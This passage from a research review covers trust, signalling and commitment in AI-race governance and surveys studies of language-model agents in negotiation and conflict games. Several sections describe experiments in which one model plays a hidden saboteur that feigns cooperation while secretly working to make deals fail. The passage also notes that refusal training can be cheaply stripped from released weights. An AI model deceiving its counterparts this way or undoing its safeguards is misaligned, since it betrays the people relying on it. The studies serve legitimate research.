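| Reducible costs | At the start, but its later actions can offset them | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

The example of the two labs suggests also asking which of them a given measure would burden more. Testing facilities cost a predatory lab about as much as a cooperative one, so building them is weak evidence of motive, even though the tests may be useful. Continuing verification is better evidence than its classification as an installment cost suggests, because although both labs pay for the inspectors' visits, the findings harm only a lab that breaks the agreement.

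A public commitment constrains a lab only if somebody will punish the lab for breaking it. Customers may not care about a breach, and investors may even welcome it. CSET also warns that companies may weigh these consequences differently from governments, and that their interests may conflict with those of their home country. Rivals may therefore learn little from a government's promise about what that country's companies will do.

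In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the much harder question of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained an overwhelming advantage. An adversary that did not believe this might attack before the United States gained that advantage.

Sunk costs fail here for the same reason an equal price fails to separate the two labs. A restrained United States would accept a sunk cost to avoid the attack. An aggressive one would accept an even larger one, because avoiding the attack would also give it the chance to dominate its rivals. Patell and Guest prove this by contradiction. If adversaries trusted every state that sent a certain signal, an aggressive state would do better by sending it too, so the signal would no longer justify trust.

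They think a penalty is more promising if it exceeds what an aggressive state would gain by breaking its promise. They suggest, among other things, placing AI chips in a country the United States does not control and letting the United States use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. In the example of the two labs, a deposit worth 1.2 that a lab lost by racing would work like the penalty. But the gains from overwhelming power could be so large that no politically acceptable deposit would match them, and an attacker with that much power might take its chips back.

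Verification is difficult too. Patell and Guest, drawing on Baker and colleagues (2025), say an adversary would have to check that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not help with such an attack, and that there are no other highly capable systems. Checking the second claim might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States to rule out secret data centers. A system that passed inspection could also be altered afterwards, because anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

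Judging what a general-purpose AI model is for is harder than counting tanks. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that civilian models are cheap to adapt for military use, which makes it hard to tell why a state is developing one. Agreements that limit something measurable, such as the computing power used for training, avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on the model's purpose.

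Complete reassurance may not be necessary, however. In Patell and Guest's model, an adversary compares what it would lose by attacking now with what it would lose if the United States later turned on it. Suppose these losses are 4 and 10. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of the later loss is above 40 percent, so a signal can prevent an attack by keeping the adversary's estimate below that level, even without proving good intentions. An adversary that sees a 60 percent chance that the United States is aggressive, but only a 50 percent chance that the United States will gain the advantage, puts the danger at 30 percent and does not attack.

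### When motives change or conflict

All these arguments treat a player's type as fixed. Patell and Guest use the term "type shift problem" for the objection that it can change. New leaders may want different things, and the same leaders may change their minds once they have the power to do as they like. An honest signal sent today may therefore be a poor guide to what its sender will do in five years.

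Governments can change course much sooner than that. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the US government for reversing itself on access to Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic. It adds that the government was by then regulating powerful AI in a way it had previously indicated it would not. Anyone who relied on the earlier position would have been wrong, whether or not the government was sincere at the time.

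An organization can also have several motives at once. A lab's safety researchers may invite inspectors in good faith while its sales department presses for an early release. The inspection is then evidence of which group had more influence when the lab agreed to it. Baliga and Sjöström concede that their model treats a nation as a single actor. They suggest that extremists who dislike a reconciliation might riot to frighten the other country's leader into arming.

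In the example of the two labs, each can still trust the other despite some of this uncertainty. Suppose both have passed inspection, but each has a 30 percent chance of coming under predatory leadership before the pause begins. A lab that is still cooperative then puts the chance that its rival pauses at 70 percent, above the 50 percent it needs. If the chance of such a change were 60 percent, the chance that the rival pauses would be only 40 percent, and the inspection would no longer be enough.

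The best reply to the objection is to rely less on motives. A penalty above 1 gives both kinds of lab a reason to pause, so it still works if a cooperative lab becomes predatory or if one department wins an argument with another. Patell and Guest likewise favor arrangements that constrain whoever is in charge, such as giving Congress more say over the use of force and making it harder for the executive to keep AI weapons programs secret from Congress. Repeated inspections and regular diplomacy can also reveal a change of aims that a single signal would not.

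This reply has a weakness, because a player's gain from breaking its word may change along with its motives. If the payoff for racing against a rival that pauses rose from 4 to 10, the penalty would have to be above 7 instead of 1. A government might also repeal the laws meant to restrain it. But Patell and Guest note that an adversary may not need reassurance forever. If it expects to catch up in a few years, the commitment only has to hold until then.

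## Negotiations with a participant who secretly wants no deal

The predatory lab in the previous examples would have welcomed an agreement, because it gained most by racing while its rival paused. Other participants may want the talks to fail. A lab with a secret lead might join negotiations over a pause because staying away would look bad, while hoping they collapse. Researchers have put this kind of saboteur into negotiation games played by language models. They know the saboteur's real aim, so they can count how often it succeeds.

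### Six parties with secret scores

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise that teachers use to train negotiators. In one version, a company that wants to build a coastal sports zone negotiates with the ministry that would help pay for it, an environmental group, a labor union, the local governor and neighboring cities that fear losing tourists. They have to settle five issues, such as the size of the government grant and the compensation for the other cities. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

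Each party has a secret table of points for the options, with a maximum of 100, and a minimum total that it will accept. For example, a £2 billion grant is worth 35 points to the company, and a £1 billion grant is worth 20. The parties talk for 24 rounds, and then the company makes a final proposal. The negotiation succeeds if this proposal meets the minimums of at least five of the six parties, including the company and the ministry. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 deals meet this condition.

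The same language model plays all six parties, and its instructions differ between variants. Cooperative parties are told to prefer any deal above their minimum to no deal. A greedy party is told to get as many points as it can but still aim for a deal. An adversarial party is told to make the negotiation fail, and it values failure at more than 100 points, so no deal can satisfy it. The other parties do not know about these instructions.

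Abdelnabi and colleagues found that greed and sabotage both reduced agreement among parties played by GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the test with two other models. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that succeeded in each case, out of about 20.

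| Variant | GPT-4 (original study) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Environmental group greedy | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Company greedy | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Saboteur that chooses its own target | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58 | 70 | 85 |

Only a greedy company reduced agreement across all three models, which makes sense because the company writes the final proposal. The saboteur did not reduce agreement at all in the repeat. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues still consider the original finding on adversarial behavior confirmed, partly because the saboteur's assigned target ended up with fewer points, which is a different harm from preventing a deal.

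Even the original drop from 81 to 63 percent is weak evidence, because it amounts to about four negotiations out of 20 and could be chance. The test was also harder with a saboteur present. In the cooperative game, a deal could succeed even if any one of the four parties without a veto didn't get its minimum. With a saboteur that no deal could satisfy, all five other parties had to get their minimum.

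A deeper problem is that the parties never vote, as García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*. The program counts a party as accepting if the final proposal meets its minimum, so a saboteur can affect the result only by influencing the company. When the researchers had GPT-4o mini play the company without communicating with the others, it proposed a successful deal 80 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when all six parties talked. It could evidently guess what everyone wanted from the parties' names and the descriptions of the issues. If the company can do this well without listening to anyone, the game is a poor test of the damage a saboteur does by talking.

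The GPT-4 results are now out of date. In tests by Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 90 and 95 percent of cooperative games. But researchers still use the format. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), for example, uses it to study how parties can infer each other's secret preferences from their offers and statements.

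### Twenty negotiations with the same saboteur

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, changed the game so that the parties vote and meet again. Their version, TASMAN (Trust-Augmented Strategic Multi-Agent Negotiation), has five parties: a logistics company, a city transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. The first negotiation is about permits for freight hubs on city streets. There are five issues with four options each, so 1,024 deals are possible.

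In each round, one party proposes a complete deal and the other four vote on it without seeing each other's votes. The first deal to get four of the five votes, counting the proposer's as a yes, becomes final. If no deal gets four votes within 15 rounds, the negotiation fails and each party receives its no-deal payoff. The same five parties go through 20 negotiations on different projects. Sarker and colleagues ran ten such series, or 200 negotiations, for each condition.

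The aviation safety board is the saboteur. Its public priorities are ordinary, and it appears to want an acceptable deal. But no deal could be worth more than 100 points to it, and it privately values failure at more than that. The other parties see only its proposals, votes and public explanations, so when it rejects a deal they cannot tell whether it is a saboteur or an honest party with high demands.

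Each of the four honest parties is either pragmatic or a hard bargainer. Pragmatic parties readily accept a deal that meets their minimum and includes one or two of their main wishes. Hard bargainers hold out for more until they are convinced the others have nothing left to give. The main set of negotiations has two of each. A second set uses different secret scores and has one hard bargainer and three pragmatic parties.

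Sarker and colleagues designed every negotiation to have between 7 and 10 deals that met the minimum of all four honest parties. Four votes are enough to pass a deal, so the honest parties could always have passed one of these without the saboteur.

### What one certain refusal does to a vote

Suppose an honest party proposes a deal to four voters, and each honest voter accepts it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The deal passes if at most one voter refuses. If all four voters are honest, there is a 41 percent chance that all of them accept and a 41 percent chance that exactly three do, so the deal passes 82 percent of the time. If one voter always refuses, the other three must all accept, and the chance falls to 0.8³, or 51 percent.

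| Chance that each honest voter accepts | Deal passes with four honest voters | Deal passes with three honest voters and a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 73% |
| 80% | 82% | 51% |
| 50% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 8% | 3% |

The rules allow only one refusal, and the saboteur uses it, so any honest voter can block the deal. But the honest parties can make up to 12 proposals between them over a whole negotiation. If each had an independent 51 percent chance of passing, the chance that all 12 would fail would be less than one in 5,000.

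In the main set, however, more than half of the negotiations failed when the parties had no trust scores, so the honest parties must have refused much more often than in this example. Hard bargainers played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 72 percent of the deals that met their own minimum, and those played by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast rejected 81 percent.

Such hard bargaining makes a saboteur much more effective. Suppose a pragmatic party proposes a deal and the other pragmatic party accepts it. Because the saboteur refuses, the deal passes only if both hard bargainers accept. If each accepts 28 percent of the time, independently of the other, the deal passes only 8 percent of the time. If a party that accepted the deal replaced the saboteur, only one hard bargainer would need to accept, and the deal would pass 48 percent of the time.

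### How the parties form and carry forward trust

In some conditions, each party keeps a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. After every negotiation, each party receives the full public record of proposals, votes and explanations and updates its scores. It does not see this record again, so it carries only the scores into the next negotiation. Two parties may trust each other to different degrees. For example, the couriers may trust the transport department more than the department trusts them.

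Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating the scores. The first is the beta reputation system, an established method they adapted to language models. The model counts good and bad events for each of the other parties. A good event is when a party accepts an offer that meets its stated conditions. A bad event is when a party rejects, without explanation, a deal it earlier endorsed, but a refusal alone does not count against it.

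A program then converts the counts into shares that add up to 1, multiplies the totals from earlier negotiations by 0.9 so that older evidence counts for less, and adds the new shares. If G and B are the resulting totals of good and bad evidence, the trust score is (G + 1)/(G + B + 2). A party with three good events and one bad one in the first negotiation has G = 0.75 and B = 0.25, so its score is 0.58. If it behaves the same way in the second negotiation, its score rises to 0.62.

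With the other two methods, the model itself grades each party's latest conduct from 0 to 1. The new trust score is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the grade, so a grade of 0.2 lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.41. Under the rubric method, the model bases the grade on five measures, such as how often a party's refusal helped a deal fail by one vote and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. Under the free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria.

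### How reliably they found the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues count the saboteur as detected when an honest party trusts it less than each of the other three. Random guessing would detect it a quarter of the time. By the fifth negotiation of the main set, the detection rate was between 82.5 and 100 percent, depending on the model and the method.

No method was best for both models. Averaged over all 20 negotiations, free-form judgment detected the saboteur about 98 percent of the time with Gemini but only 75 to 89 percent with Grok, while the rubric detected it 74 to 77 percent of the time with Gemini and 95 to 97 percent with Grok. The beta reputation system detected it 89 to 95 percent of the time with both. A saboteur played by Grok was generally harder to detect than one played by Gemini.

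These rates do not show how often an innocent party would come under suspicion, because every negotiation included a saboteur. Someone almost always ranks last, so a group without a saboteur might have distrusted its toughest honest member instead. The votes of parties that used Gemini and the rubric show signs of this. When they voted on a proposal from someone they distrusted, the proposer was the saboteur less than a third of the time. Most of the other distrusted proposers were honest hard bargainers.

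The opposite mistake also occurred. When Grok used free-form judgment and had instructions on how to use trust, hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while pragmatic parties gave it 0.31. In their private reasoning, hard bargainers often took steady refusal as a sign of reliability, whereas pragmatic parties took it as unwillingness to cooperate, which may explain the gap. The models described their free-form criteria as about three quarters consistency and willingness to compromise, and at most 3 percent obstruction. A party that refuses everything for the same stated reasons can do well on consistency.

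### What trust did for agreement

Sarker and colleagues then tested whether knowing whom to trust helped the parties agree. Some parties received their trust scores with only a general explanation of what they meant. Others also received instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting. The researchers gave the same instructions to parties whose scores were always 0.5 and to parties whose scores were random.

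The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. The real scores come from the free-form method.

| Model and honest parties | No trust scores | Real scores, no instructions | Real scores and instructions | All scores 0.5 and instructions | Random scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 45.0 | 68.5 | 49.0 | 55.5 |
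| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 41.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 48.5 | 52.5 | 31.0 | 33.5 |

Compared with having no trust scores, agreement rose most for Grok with one hard bargainer, from 45.5 to 68.5 percent. The beta reputation system produced the same gain in that case. Without instructions, no method of forming trust raised agreement by a statistically significant amount with either model.

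The instructions also depended on real information. Fixed scores lowered agreement in three of the four rows, and random scores made no statistically clear difference. Grok reached 55.5 percent with random scores in the same set, 13 points less than with real ones, so the 23 points can't all be credited to knowing who the saboteur was.

Better detection by itself did little to help the parties reach agreement. In one comparison, parties played by Grok began with trust scores of either 0.1 or 0.9. The suspicious parties detected the saboteur 14 percentage points more often, but they reached agreement in 51.5 percent of negotiations, compared with 53.5 percent for the trusting parties. That difference in agreement rates could easily be due to chance.

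Sarker and colleagues separated forming trust from using it by giving the scores that parties had formed without instructions to parties that had instructions. In the set with one hard bargainer, this raised Grok's agreement rate from 35.5 to 66 percent with the beta reputation system, from 37 to 65 percent with the rubric, and from 45 to 61.5 percent with free-form judgment. The information about the saboteur was the same, so the improvement came from how the parties used it.

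Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could achieve with its trust scores, given the best possible instructions, and the rate it actually achieves. Nobody knows the best possible instructions, so the experiment can only estimate the gap's minimum size. For Grok, the estimated minimum was 16.5 to 30.5 points with one hard bargainer, depending on the method. With two, it was only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

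Gemini gained less from trust, although its free-form trust scores were the most accurate. In games with two hard bargainers, no form of trust significantly changed its agreement rate, and in games with one hard bargainer, its largest gain was 16 points. In the main set, when one of Gemini's hard bargainers cast the vote that blocked an acceptable deal, Gemini had ignored or overridden its own trust scores in 74 to 94 percent of cases, compared with 10 to 16 percent for Grok.

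### How honest parties blocked their own deals

Many of the failed negotiations nearly succeeded. An honest party proposed a deal that met the minimum of all four honest parties, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected it. In the main set, this happened in about 90 percent of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores and in up to 48 percent of Grok's.

Under the rules, a single refusal could not defeat a deal, so if the saboteur refused and the other honest voters accepted, the hard bargainer's vote decided the outcome. The hard bargainer that blocked the deal usually trusted the saboteur least, but it recognized in only 0.8 percent of cases that the saboteur's refusal made its own vote decisive. Some hard bargainers instead reasoned that the deal would fail however they voted, because the saboteur was sure to reject it.

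Holding out can be sensible for a while. Suppose a hard bargainer would get 67 points without a deal and 77 from the deal on offer, but hopes for a later one worth 92. Refusing risks 10 points for a chance to gain 15, which makes sense if the chance of getting the better deal is above 40 percent. In round 3, the chance may seem that high. But the other hard bargainer may be waiting for a different deal, and the saboteur will help to block both. Each bargainer's preferred deal is then much less likely than they assume, and each round of waiting leaves fewer chances to settle.

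Trust helped when it changed this calculation. In the main set, when Grok's hard bargainers had no instructions, they explained 35 percent of their acceptances of honest proposals by saying that the saboteur would keep blocking. With instructions and the same trust scores, the share was 62 percent. Proposers also became more likely to design deals that could pass without the party they distrusted.

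Low trust also made voters doubt offers that met their own minimum, although an offer had the same value whoever made it. In this game, a deal that passed was final and could not hide a trap, so voters did not need to know why a saboteur would propose an acceptable one.

It is unclear how much the saboteur is to blame, because Sarker and colleagues included one in every condition and had no ordinary negotiations for comparison. Language models can fail to agree even without a saboteur. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of models to agree on a number when none had a stake in which number was chosen. Groups with no disruptive member still did not agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. Most failures came from stalling or running out of time. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that models also failed in groups where theory guarantees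 that a suitable procedure could produce agreement. The theory requires at least four members if one is disruptive. TASMAN meets this requirement with five, but its parties also have conflicting interests, which makes their task harder.

A saboteur does not always do much harm. Two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, reached agreement in 94.5 and 95.5 percent of the main negotiations with the saboteur present and no trust scores. Some of GPT-5.4-Mini's agreements gave a party less than its minimum, but this was rare with DeepSeek. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini and Grok because these left room for trust to improve the results. The trust-agreement gap therefore describes models that already had trouble agreeing, and it may not apply to others.

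### What limits the transfer to diplomacy

A saboteur is much easier to overcome in TASMAN than in many international negotiations, because four parties can bind the fifth. Once the four identify the saboteur, they can agree on a deal without its consent. If a treaty needs everyone's consent, the saboteur can block it every time, and the others can only exclude the saboteur or give up. Excluding a small participant may matter little, but excluding a leading state or lab in a race to advanced AI could defeat the purpose, because the others would be pausing while it continued.

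A deal in the game also takes effect automatically. A real party that wants an agreement to fail can still break it after signing, as defections from treaties in role-play games show. Diplomats therefore have to judge both whether a party wants a deal and whether it will keep one. A high trust score based on the party's conduct in negotiations might not predict whether it will comply.

Few real negotiators are as immovable as the saboteur, whose payoff rules out every possible deal. The lab with a secret lead that expected 1.8 without an agreement would refuse a treaty worth 1.6 but accept one worth 1.9. If the others had labeled it a saboteur and worked around it, they would have lost a party they could have persuaded with a better offer. TASMAN cannot test for this mistake, because the saboteur would never accept any deal and every honest party already has an acceptable one available.

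Diplomats also cannot count on such a deal existing. The researchers knew every party's minimum, so they could say when a hard bargainer had blocked an acceptable deal. In a real negotiation, the same refusal might mean that the proposal was unacceptable, that the delegation expected a better one, or that it wanted the talks to fail. Outsiders who see only the votes should therefore be slower to blame the party that refuses most often.

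Governments also have fewer chances to learn. In TASMAN, the parties, their roles and the saboteur's aim stay the same for 20 negotiations, and every vote is public. Rival governments may negotiate only one major AI treaty, and their leaders and motives can change during the talks. But they have sources of information the models lacked, including private conversations, intelligence reports and each other's conduct under earlier treaties.

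The players' behavior may not transfer either. Sarker and colleagues instructed the hard bargainers to be reluctant to settle, and language models may not play such roles as people would. But the number of refusals needed to block a deal does not depend on who is playing. In any negotiation where a deal can pass with one refusal but not two, a delegation that expects another party to refuse should treat its own vote as a veto. The chair could remind everyone of this before each vote.

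## Language models given a role that conflicts with their payoff

In the negotiation experiments, the saboteur's role and payoff both favored failure. In other simulations, the two conflict. For example, a language model may play an environmental activist in a game that gives it more points for staying quiet than for campaigning. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested whether models in this position follow the role or the points.

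### Four roles and sixteen outcomes

The game has four players: an industrialist who pollutes or produces cleanly, a government that regulates or does not, an activist who campaigns or saves resources, and a citizen who buys cheap goods or green ones. Each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. There are 16 possible outcomes, each with a payoff for every player.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad wrote 53 scenarios. All four players protecting the environment is an equilibrium in the 41 Green-dominant scenarios, while in the 12 Tragedy-dominant ones the equilibrium is instead for nobody to protect it. In a debt crisis, for example, the industrialist gets between 9.5 and 15 points by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, whatever the others do.

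Some prompts included a short description of the player's role. For example, one described the activist as coordinating public pressure for ambitious climate action and risking a loss of momentum by staying silent. Other prompts described the model only as a player in a strategic game. Some prompts gave the full payoff table, while others gave a story from which the model had to infer its incentives. In each game, one model played all four players. The models were Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

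The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an equilibrium when the players could see the payoffs. Each figure comes from 60 Tragedy-dominant or 205 Green-dominant games.

| Model | Tragedy-dominant, with roles | Tragedy-dominant, without roles | Green-dominant, with roles | Green-dominant, without roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 65.0 | 97.6 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 90.0 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
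| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 93.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 90.2 | 50.2 |

With or without roles, when the players could not see the payoffs, at most 7 percent of the Tragedy-dominant games ended in an equilibrium, compared with at least 89 percent of the Green-dominant ones. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that designers who give a model a role are also choosing their simulation's outcome, often without realizing it.

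### Whether the role really outweighed the payoff

A game reaches the Tragedy equilibrium only if all four players make the matching choice, so the zeros in the table do not prove that players with roles ignored their payoffs. If the activist always campaigned and the other three always followed their payoffs, the result would still be zero. If each player independently followed its payoff 80 percent of the time, only 41 percent of games would reach the equilibrium. At 50 percent, only 6 percent would.

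Some players with roles evidently did follow their payoffs. When players could see the payoff table, none of the Tragedy-dominant games ended with all four protecting the environment either, so their choices must have been mixed. Manoranjan and Gaikwad quote one Qwen player in the industrialist role that still chose to pollute because it would earn 14 or 15 points.

According to the paper's appendix, the prompts without a role also added an instruction to reason toward an equilibrium. Part of the jump from 0 to 90 percent may therefore come from telling Qwen to follow the payoffs, rather than from removing its identity. The researchers wrote another version that kept the role but told players to maximize their points and use the role only for style. Results from that version could help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports only combined results for the different wordings. On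 average, those wordings produced more than two kinds of outcome in the same scenario.

The Green-dominant scenarios raise another doubt. Without roles, Qwen 32B reached an equilibrium in 96 percent of these games when it could not see the payoffs and in only 17 percent when it could. A player that reliably followed its payoffs should not have done so much worse once it knew them. Qwen may have misread the table of 64 numbers, and Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge that such tables may be too hard for these models. The appendix also lists no Tragedy outcomes for the games that the main text counts as Tragedy equilibria, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

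The study is therefore good evidence that changing the wording can reverse a simulation's result, but weaker evidence that a model's identity influences its behavior more than its incentives do.

### A safety-minded lab that gains by racing

Suppose a designer tells a language model that it is playing a lab that puts safety first, but gives it the payoffs of the predatory lab in the earlier example: 4 for racing while its rival pauses and 3 if both pause. The model pauses in 90 of 100 games. The designer might conclude that a strong safety culture can resist competitive pressure, but the model may have paused because its description suggested it should.

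The designer can test whether the role or the payoffs drive a model's choices by changing one thing at a time. If the lab still pauses in 90 games after the reward for racing rises from 4 to 40, the payoffs have little influence. If it races in 85 games once the description calls it ambitious instead of safety-minded, the result depends mostly on that one word. The designer should also record each player's choices separately, because one player who ignores its payoffs can change the joint outcome even when the other three follow theirs.

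The interpretation also depends on what the points represent. If they cover everything the lab cares about, a lab that put safety first would not get its highest payoff from racing. A model that receives both the description and the payoffs is therefore given two contradictory accounts of its preferences, and neither choice is clearly a mistake. If the points represent only profit, a lab that gives some of them up for safety is acting on a dual objective.

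A clearer design would put both goals into the payoffs. The player could have a neutral name. It would receive one point for each unit of profit and a fixed number of points for each accident it avoids. The designer would then know exactly how much the game rewards safety relative to profit, and could vary that amount without changing the player's description.

### A race that people played first

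Manoranjan and Gaikwad used small models and did not test whether larger ones respond in the same way. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) compared people with much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They used a different game, the race from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han wrote that earlier paper and also worked on the new study.

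In each round of this two-player race, safe work moves a company forward by 1 step and unsafe work by 1.5. Unsafe work also earns more points right away: 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival works safely, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival works unsafely. The company that is ahead at the end wins a 100-point prize, and tied companies share it.

A company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its points. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If the maximum is 60 percent and the winner worked unsafely in a third of the rounds, it has a 20 percent chance of losing everything. A company that finishes behind keeps its points from the rounds, however unsafely it worked.

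From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The table shows what a company can expect in a race that lasts nine rounds.

| What the companies do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always work safely | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always work unsafely | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| It always works unsafely, its rival safely | 109 | 49 | 12 |
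| It works unsafely once, its rival never | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| It always works safely, its rival unsafely | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One unsafe round is enough to beat a rival that always works safely, because any lead wins the whole prize. The companies don't know which round will be the last, so it is hard to save the unsafe round for the end, when the rival could no longer respond. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, the companies do slightly better if both always work unsafely, so they have little reason for restraint. At the higher risks, both would gain a lot from restraint, but each is tempted to edge ahead.

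### How people ran the race

Domingos and Han recruited players through the online platform Prolific and analyzed the choices of 338 people. They expected players to work more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no difference. Each person's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict who would work unsafely.

They examined how players responded to one another only after seeing these results. The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. When a player was level with its rival and had just worked safely, its odds of working unsafely next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just worked unsafely.

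The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just worked safely, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of working unsafely by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. When a player had just worked unsafely and the rival safely, the estimates point slightly the other way. Domingos and Han warn that a player's choice depends on the whole history of the race, so these patterns do not isolate the effect of a single round.

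### How the models ran it

In the two-player races, each model played against a copy of itself. The table compares people with six of the seven models in the main comparison.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Its lead or deficit |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The maximum risk |
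| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None was strong |
| People | 56% | The rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | The maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | The maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but did not respond to its rival as people did. Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to its rival, as people did, but worked unsafely less than half as often as they did.

People also varied much more than any model. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Running one model a thousand times may therefore give a precise estimate of its behavior without reproducing the variation among a thousand people.

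Claude Opus 5 worked unsafely in almost every decision when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent. Given the payoffs for nine rounds, this is the better policy for two players who always make the same choice. A regulator who relied on this simulation would conclude that companies become careful once the danger to themselves is high enough. The human players' behavior supports that conclusion much less, since many kept working unsafely even at the highest risk.

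The newer models also followed role descriptions closely. Pham and colleagues told them that the company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious attitude to the most daring raised the share of unsafe choices by 82 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and by 98 for GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5-nano changed least, by about 50 points. Among people, the share differed by only about five points between those most and least willing to take risks in the separate task.

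This suggests that stronger models have not become indifferent to their roles, but it does not repeat the test by Manoranjan and Gaikwad. A model given an attitude to risk has fairly direct guidance on how to choose, while a model given a label such as "activist" must work out what the role implies. A model that follows an instruction to be daring may be doing what the designer asked.

### Whether the models understood the game

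Pham and colleagues recommend checking whether a model can follow the game before interpreting its choices. They ran this check on Qwen2.5 7B, one of the models from the environmental game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Showing it the result of the arithmetic raised its overall score from 52 to 76 percent.

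A player can lose track of its position and still give a sensible reason for its next choice, so an experimenter who reads only the reason may mistake an arithmetic error for ambition or caution. Pham and colleagues report the full test only for Qwen, so the newer models' choices still need the same test.

They also presented the same race to Qwen as eight different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The choice of story changed the results in six comparisons when P meant safe, but in none when Q did. Qwen's choices depended on the letters, even though the letters had no bearing on the payoffs. The researchers acknowledge that the test had design flaws, and Qwen failed the accompanying comprehension test. The result is still a good reason to run a simulation with more than one wording.

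### Private explanations and the effect of messages

When the players are language models, an experimenter can ask each one to explain its choices privately and compare those explanations with what it tells the others. Chupilkin (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, using a simple game of war and peace. In each period, two players choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. A player does best by attacking a peaceful rival, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst by doing nothing while the rival attacks.

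The game ends after ten periods, but players of the basic version do not know this. Chupilkin compared the basic version with a three-player version, a two-player version in which the players know the number of periods, and a two-player version in which they can send non-binding public messages. Each model played each version 20 times. The percentages of games ending in war below are calculated from the averages and differences he reports.

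| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All models | 65 | 81 | 100 | 43 |

Adding a third player or letting players know when the game would end never made war less common, and letting them exchange messages never made it more common. The amount of conflict depended heavily on the model. The basic game had no wars with Claude Sonnet, but war was almost unavoidable with GPT-5.

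When the game had a known end, Gemini reasoned by backward induction in its private explanation and named the method. In the tenth and last period, neither player has later periods to consider, so both should attack. If both expect this, neither gains by holding back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Models have probably read this standard textbook argument many times in training, so their agreement with the theory is weaker evidence about governments than it would be if they had never seen it.

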